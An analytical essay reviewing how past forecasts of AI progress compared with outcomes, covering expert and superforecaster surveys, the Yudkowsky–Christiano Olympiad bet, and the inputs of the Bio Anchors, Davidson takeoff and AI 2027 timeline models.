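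Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch describes these views as fairly common in the AI safety community, so the survey tests the community's ordinary members as well as its famous ones.

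| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
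| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks. The difference was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was off by 7.1 percentage points and a forecast of no change would have been off by 9.2. On public concern, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate, off by less than 0.2 points compared with about 1.4 for the median respondent.

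The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median answer before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median answer after it was about 10% above. The median of all the answers was almost exactly right. The starting value also came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final result came from Epoch's, in which o3 had scored only about 18.7%.

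Epoch first reported an OSWorld outcome of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. A major update in July changed most of the benchmark's tasks, so the starting and final scores come from partly different tests.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch read the reasons given by a few dozen respondents and found that some had not extended the existing trend. Many also thought that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores because doing so would bring more scrutiny. Part of the error therefore came from misjudging what companies would report rather than what AI could do.

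Epoch found the revenue result the most striking. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times from the survey's starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The same growth from Epoch's estimate of $6.4 billion for the end of 2024 would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8 times in a single year, which very few people expected.

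Cotra came third in the survey even though her revenue forecast of $17 billion was barely better than the median. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The usual complaint is the opposite, that AI forecasters overestimate how useful AI will be. Her result also shows that a forecaster can rank highly despite a large error if most others make the same error.

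Respondents could add 80% ranges to their answers, and just over a third gave valid ones. These ranges contained the true value 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue. Across all seven questions in the table, they contained it about 77% of the time, close to the 80% target. The roughly 900 ranges are weaker evidence of good calibration than their number suggests, because they all forecast the same seven outcomes. If one more outcome had surprised respondents as much as revenue did, the average would have fallen well below 80%.

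### Three risk questions and one Brier score

The survey also covered the ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which graded the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical.

| Risk | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
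| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The three resolved questions have squared errors of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.1225, which average to a Brier score of 0.26. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

Respondents who knew something about these questions could still have got this score. If OpenAI had left the weapons rating at medium, the same forecasts would have scored 0.12, so that one decision more than doubled the score. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these three probabilities would score about 0.23 on average. The questions also aren't independent, since all three ratings depend on how capable OpenAI's models became in the same year and how cautiously the company rated them.

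On weapons, Epoch concluded that respondents had underestimated how much AI could help people with only basic training. But companies raised these ratings partly as a precaution, as a reader objected when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a similar claim in *AI 2027*. The respondents were clearly wrong about the rating, but they may have been less wrong about what the models could do.

### Short and long timelines

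People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 also gave higher forecasts for the benchmarks. Their forecasts were not measurably worse than those of people with later dates. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and the group expecting this by 2030 averaged −0.014, against +0.059 for the others. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

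This result counts equally against the idea that people with short timelines were badly wrong about the near future and the idea that they predicted it more accurately than others did. But the survey included few real sceptics, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040 and most of the "long" timelines were in the 2030s.

Benchmarks may also fail to capture the main disagreement between forecasters. Epoch contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that general AI is decades away. People on both sides can expect test scores to rise quickly and still disagree about how much this brings AI closer to doing all human work, and forecasts of next year's scores can't settle that disagreement.

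### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting, arguing in teams and revising their answers. The tournament closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines with the institute, the median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

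The institute checked 38 of the 172 questions in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI then achieved:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
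| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, because the experts did worse on other topics. The experts had expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They may simply have expected faster progress in every technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

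Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it was no better than the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it was slightly better than predicting no change. The institute notes that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly, which favours such rules. Predicting no change would have failed on the AI benchmarks.

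Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with short deadlines. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The Olympiad result, by contrast, came nearly three years after the tournament closed, in a field that was changing much faster than most of geopolitics. Superforecasters may also lose their lead to AI. In September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

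The tournament's long-range AI forecasts came from small groups. Five "domain experts" gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that general AI exists, compared with 1% among superforecasters. Five domain experts also gave a median chance of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When the institute asked 23 domain experts the same question in a follow-up survey, the median was 5%.

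The organisers had hoped to learn from short-run forecasting accuracy whose views on existential risk to trust. They found almost no relationship between how accurate forecasters were and how worried they were about existential risk.

### LEAP and the institute's later results

A single tournament can't show whether people learn from their mistakes. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people every month and repeats some old ones. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeated questions may help separate real changes of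 mind from noise.

The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out that this share is not a probability. Someone certain that 30% of voters will choose a candidate should answer 30% to a question like this, even though the candidate is almost sure to lose.

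In late 2025 LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on its hardest section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years early.

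The number is less reliable than it looks because, as a reader noted, the section had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The forecast of 14% was still far too low, since it amounted to about two problems.

By spring 2026 superforecasters no longer looked slower than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their forecasts for two milestones:

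| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

If general AI arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. These dates aren't directly comparable with the 2022 forecasts because the definition and the people differ. But the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about the size of AI's effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters who answered both times raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts did. This is some evidence that the superforecasters noticed they had been too slow.

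### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and compare them with those of a 2016 survey. The dates are when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people |
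|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two columns describe almost the same event, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet their 2023 dates are nearly 70 years apart. The form of the question also matters. The 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named a year and asked for the probability. A single survey can therefore be cited in support of the 2040s, the 2050s or the next century.

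*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey because of an old habit of placing it 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2023 date was 24 years ahead, but the earlier dates were 45 and 38 years ahead, so this series offers little evidence of such a habit. The launch of ChatGPT is a more likely reason, since it happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when nearly all of the change occurred.

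Researchers' forecasts of nearer milestones can already be checked, because those in the first survey expected AI to reach many of them within a decade. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported that survey, noted that political experts had forecast worse than crude statistical rules, but expressed hope that AI progress would prove more regular than politics. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts for the 32 milestones with events about seven years later and concluded that, overall, researchers had neither underestimated nor exaggerated progress. Progress still varied by task, with AI able to write school essays while robots couldn't yet fold laundry.

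The surveys also asked about an intelligence explosion, and the median researcher gave the argument for it about even odds of being right. But the median researcher put the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession at 10% two years after it reached human level, and 60% after 30 years. Researchers seem to have found the argument plausible while doubting that AI would improve so quickly. Nobody can score these answers until human-level AI exists.

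### Todd's comparison

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared how forecasters had done over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He thought that when a leader predicted something within six months, a reader would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months.

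Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, so he had an interest in the result. He also counted his own errors. Of his five formal forecasts, two fell outside his ranges and both were much too slow. Most of the figures in his article hold up, but some need correction:

| Todd's figure | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| AI scored 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI gives 40.7% |
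| AI scored 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025 | The Forecasting Research Institute gives 33% for GPT-5.2 on the hardest section |
| Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April | Only the public's median was 3 hours; METR added the result, 3 hours 6 minutes, on 8 May |
| Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025; the result was 5.7% | The Forecasting Research Institute gives a level of 4.1% of US work hours in November 2024 |
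| OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December | You and Bye give $105 billion in August |

When METR published the figure, the time horizon was therefore about to exceed the forecasts of experts and superforecasters. The forecast for work is odd because, if Todd's figure is right, most panellists expected no growth in a year of heavy investment in AI.

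Todd also points out that AI revenue has exceeded the forecast in *AI 2027*, which had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. He reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

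The evidence that forecasters underestimated progress is strong for benchmarks and revenue. A review of an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, published by Open Philanthropy, also found this for benchmarks. The ranking of the groups is less certain. Superforecasters clearly predicted slower progress than experts did in 2022, but LEAP has usually found small differences between them, and in spring 2026 superforecasters were slightly ahead of experts on time horizons.

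Timing also exaggerates the pattern. If AI passes a forecast for December 2026 in May, graders can immediately say the forecast was too low, but they can't be sure that a forecast is too high until December. Anyone grading in October will therefore find more forecasts that were too low than too high, even if both errors turn out to be equally common.

Company leaders are the hardest group to compare with the others, because they didn't answer the same questions. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Musk saying in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Multiplying that one-year timeline by Todd's factor of one to three puts the deadline between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and that deadline hasn't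 passed either. Todd's rule may work for predictions about the next product or test score, but the leaders' boldest claims are still unresolved.

### The Olympiad bet

The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano was a rare attempt to quantify their long disagreement. In late 2021, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer.

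Yudkowsky gave gold about twice the probability that Christiano did. A reader who had thought them equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this kind of question, which is a modest change. Both had thought gold unlikely, and if they had stated exactly 16% and 8%, their Brier scores would be about 0.71 and 0.85. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave almost the same probability as Christiano.

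The bet is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky expects AI progress to be more sudden than Christiano does, so an early gold fits his view slightly better, but steady progress can also be fast. In 2025 every AI system failed the hardest problem in the contest, and in 2026 several got full marks. These two steps look more like quick improvement than a single leap. Success at contest problems also doesn't establish that AI can speed up AI research, which an intelligence explosion requires.

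### Ten predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra named five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI could do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, AI should be able to do about four of the first group and one of the second. She reviewed all ten in August, again on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | 80% task | Verdict in August | 20% task | Verdict in August |
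|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a new strategy game | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from achieved |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not achieved |
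| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably achieved | Make an excellent ten-hour text game, or an excellent story game | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Achieved | Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra relied heavily on two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, to check the evidence. Fable answered that the birthday party had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol answered that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. The prediction about the mathematics paper was hard to score because of its wording. AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that it couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She counted the prediction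 as beaten "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

If the year had ended in August, with the story game and the paper counted as achieved and the party not, her Brier score would have been 0.22. If AI also completes the party and short film tasks by December, the score improves to 0.10. If a stricter grader then rejects the paper, it becomes 0.04, the best possible score with these probabilities. Well-calibrated forecasts of 80% and 20% average 0.16, so whether her result is good or poor depends on three or four disputed tasks.

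Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The ten verdicts can't confirm this, because she had said how likely AI was to do each task by the end of December, but not when in the year she expected it. AI could pass one of the 80% tasks in June without being ahead of her forecast.

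## Checking the inputs of a forecasting model

Cotra's best-known forecast is a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. It gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody can grade that date yet, but she calculated it from a few inputs, such as the price of computing, and several years of data now exist for most of them. A grader can compare those inputs with the measured values, then rerun the model with the measured values to see how much each error matters, since a large error in one input may barely change the date while a smaller error in another may change it by a decade.

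### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra assumed that companies could build transformative AI once they could afford enough computation to train it. In her model, this happens in the first year in which

money spent on the largest training run × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ calculations needed with 2020 algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is set to 1 in 2020 and rises to 2 when better methods get the same result with half as many calculations. The product on the left is effective compute, which Aschenbrenner later extrapolated too.

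The number on the right is the most speculative input. Cotra made several guesses at it, called "anchors", and gave each a weight. For some, she started from the computing capacity of the human brain and assumed that AI must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. She based another on all the calculations that animal brains performed during evolution. For the three quantities on the left, she projected trends in spending, prices and algorithms.

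Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, reviewed the report in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He puts the training of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, at about 10^23 calculations, and the distance still to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g every year, covering that distance takes 12 ÷ log10(g) years. Growth of 3.6 times a year, the rate Alexander attributes to Cotra, would take about 22 years. Growth of 10.7 times, the rate he takes from Epoch AI's later data, would take just under 12. (Cotra's median was later than the first figure implies because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive.)

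Alexander argues that the stranger anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the human-brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days would barely change the result, but using a different single anchor could change it a lot. If the requirement is proportional to the horizon, a one-year horizon requires about 30 million times as many calculations as a one-second horizon. Reaching the higher requirement would take 13 more years at the slower growth rate and 7 more at the faster one.

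In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of the other inputs to Cotra's model with superforecasters' predictions, keeping her estimate of the computation required. Hadshar reports that this lowered the chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. Much of the disagreement about 2050 therefore came from ordinary trends, such as how much companies would spend.

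### One bad input

Alexander found that Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She ignored the possibility that companies would let each training run go on for longer. Her big mistake was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI's later estimate was about 200%, which means algorithms become three times as efficient every year. The difference compounds:

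| Rate | Yearly gain | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 30% | 3.7 times |
| The image-recognition study she started from | 68% | 13 times |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 200% | 243 times |

After five years, a company would need 65 times as many calculations at Cotra's rate as at the later one.

Hernandez and Brown, whose study is in the middle row, retrained image-recognition models released from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. They found that the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative AI that nobody has built, and that such an AI might need progress on several separate problems. Her choice of benchmark accounts for a factor of 18 in the 65-fold error, and her adjustment for the remaining factor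 of 3.6. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and that some readers would want to adjust it the other way.

Alexander explains the benchmark's part by pointing to later research that found much faster progress on hard tasks, where a lot remains to improve, than on easy ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019.

The figure of 200% isn't settled either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of algorithmic progress, all roughly threefold or fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computation needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets either 16-fold or 60-fold a year from the same data, depending on the kind of average used. It predicts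 about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. Over five years, a twofold yearly gain compounds to 32-fold and a tenfold one to 100,000-fold. Cotra's 30% is too low by all these estimates, but the size of her error is very uncertain.

Some early critics had noticed the weakness in the model's estimate of algorithmic progress. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had based this whole input on one paper about image classifiers, although his main objection was that the model relied on computing continuing to get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing with two more years of data, expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model understated uncertainty because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Alexander thinks ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on this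 input and given more weight to early dates.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such shift has happened and progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. He gives Yudkowsky credit for a different argument, that AI would arrive before the 2050s because either current methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or people would find better ones.

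Alexander concludes that correcting only the model's estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought its forecast very close to today's forecasts. This is a weak test of the model as a whole, because today's forecasts may be wrong too. The data show that effective compute has grown faster than Cotra expected, but they can't confirm her estimate of how much transformative AI would require.

### Davidson's takeoff model

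Cotra treated algorithmic progress as a steady trend. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model, also for Open Philanthropy, in which it speeds up as AI takes over part of the research. Each doubling of research inputs, such as researchers and computing power, produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. In other words,

yearly growth in software efficiency = (yearly growth in research inputs)^1.25

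If inputs grow by a factor of 2.4 in a year, software becomes about three times as efficient. AI that can do research tasks adds to the inputs, so better software leads to more research, which leads to still better software. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would speed up the research by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by a factor of about 1.8.

He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. With constant growth, the time between them is

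log10(10,000) ÷ log10(yearly growth in effective compute)

This gives 10 years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 3.7 years if it grows 12-fold and 2 years if it grows 100-fold. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives Davidson's central prediction as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In his simulations, help from AI shortened the transition by a factor of about 2.5.

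The factor of 10,000 is much harder to check than spending or prices. Davidson thought it might be smaller mainly because human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and tripling the size of an AI model takes about ten times the computation. It could also be larger, because AI may be so much better at some tasks than at others that it does a fifth of all work long before it can do the rest. Language models' scores already suggested that some benchmarks would take 10,000 times more computation to solve than others.

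John Crox updated the model in 2025 in *Takeoff speeds update*, changing two sets of inputs separately and then together:

| Inputs changed | Date of AI that can automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Growth in computation and algorithms, from Epoch AI's data | Late 2034 |
| How much AI research the AI of 2024 could already automate | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, with slower growth in two of them.

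The third row depends on Crox's judgment that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks requires about a million times as much computation as automating 1% of them. Working forward from existing systems therefore cut the total requirement from 10^36 calculations to 2×10^32. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to base on data and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

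Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. According to Crox's own results, those numbers bring the date forward only to late 2034, and the rest of the shift comes from his estimate of what AI could already do.

Alexander and Crox also disagree about the size of the original error. Alexander compares expected growth of 3.6 times a year with actual growth of 10.7 times, while Crox compares 2.5 with about 12. Over five years, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 230 on Alexander's figures and about 2,500 on Crox's. Algorithms account for a factor of 65 in both cases, which leaves a factor of 3.5 for physical computation on Alexander's figures and nearly 40 on Crox's. If Crox is right, Davidson's model badly underestimated the growth of physical computation as well as algorithmic progress.

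### The time-horizon model behind *AI 2027*

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used a different method for the timelines in *AI 2027*. They extended METR's 80% time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic set the threshold at 1.5 months of skilled human work and Lifland at ten years. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then

H = H0 × 2^(t/T0)

where H0 is the starting horizon, t is the time since the start and T0 is the time one doubling takes. They started from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster gave this curve a probability of roughly 40%, and gave about the same to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They then added a further speed-up from AI's help with research.

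The superexponential curve has a strange property, described by titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6 and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. With t in months, the formula is

H = H0 × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the horizon becomes infinite, whatever it was at the start. The table shows the effect without any help from AI, counting a working month as 167 hours:

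| Start | Target | Doublings needed | Time at a steady rate | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 44.6 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 44.8 months |

A Reddit user tried the third and fourth cases in the real simulation by lowering the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. So titotal was right that the superexponential curve's result depended little on the starting horizon. The median moved because the forecasters had given more than half of the probability to other curves.

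Lifland and Jurkovic originally treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model. Their main argument for faster doublings was that people seem to need fewer new skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this applies to AI, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of long tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic also pointed to faster growth in the horizon since 2024. titotal answered that this could support any accelerating curve, or might be a temporary burst. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 measurements to show how little the data constrained the forecast. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of only a few months.

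titotal also ran the model backwards. A model that says how much AI will speed up research in 2027 also implies how much it had done so since 2022, and people have some idea of the answer. Run in reverse, this one implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

The forecasters preferred a second version of the model, which began with the date when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine learning research. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised because a table in the write-up listed those dates. Lifland said the curve had informed the forecasters' dates, but Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025,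 before the curve's 80% range began in early 2026.

### The reply and the rebuilt model

Lifland had checked titotal's article for factual errors before publication and accepted several of its criticisms. He agreed to remove one weak argument for the accelerating curve, and his updated model treated the 10% as uncertain. He still considered the model the least bad one available. He thought publishing it let others see where the group's estimates came from, criticise them and build something better. titotal wanted a model to have strong theoretical support or fit existing data well before anyone based decisions on it.

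Other readers were divided. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the criticism but found that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* described an earlier trial of the code with the superexponential curve's probability set to about zero, because the curve already seemed doubtful.

The group's next model, published in December 2025, supports much of the criticism. It returned to effective compute, using the time horizon to estimate how much of it the full automation of coding would need. With Lifland's median inputs and accelerating time horizons in both models, the date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later. The group broke the change down roughly as follows:

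| Reason | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding fully | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay arose because time horizons grew more slowly than the old model predicted. Checking that input alone would have missed most of the error, which was in how the model worked. The old version assumed that permanently doubling the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, even though new ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help on the way to full automation. titotal's backwards test had pointed to the same part of the model.

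The new model kept the accelerating time horizon in its median case. When Kokotajlo switched to a steady doubling time and left his other inputs unchanged, the forecast date for full automation of coding moved back five years. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, it moved back only about one year. Whether the time horizon accelerates therefore matters much less if the recent pace continues.

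The group also changed its forecast of what happens after AI has automated research. In the old model, each doubling of AI's research uplift takes about 70% as long as the one before, which produces an explosion. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only AI's improving judgment about which experiments to run is counted. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. This slower forecast came mainly from historical data on how quickly AI passed through the range of human ability on various measures.

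### Coding uplift and revenue

A model based on time horizons must specify how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, which nobody can observe before one exists. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, after METR revised its measurements and tested new models. These and some smaller changes brought his median for an Automated Coder forward by about a year and a half. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so a substantial part of the shift came from his impression of one model.

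In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, based on coding uplift and on revenue. Their favourite uses uplift. In its simplest form, it assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed due to AI, doubles at a constant rate. The waiting time is then

doubling time × log2((uplift of an Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

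| Input changed | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Automated Coder at an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 months |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 months |

The threshold matters much less here than in the time-horizon model. Present uplift matters a great deal, and researchers can measure it now, although estimates range from almost nothing to a fourfold speed-up. The doubling time is also uncertain. The Anthropic surveys, taken at face value, imply about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model in the surveys was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he deferred to other researchers who thought growth was slower.

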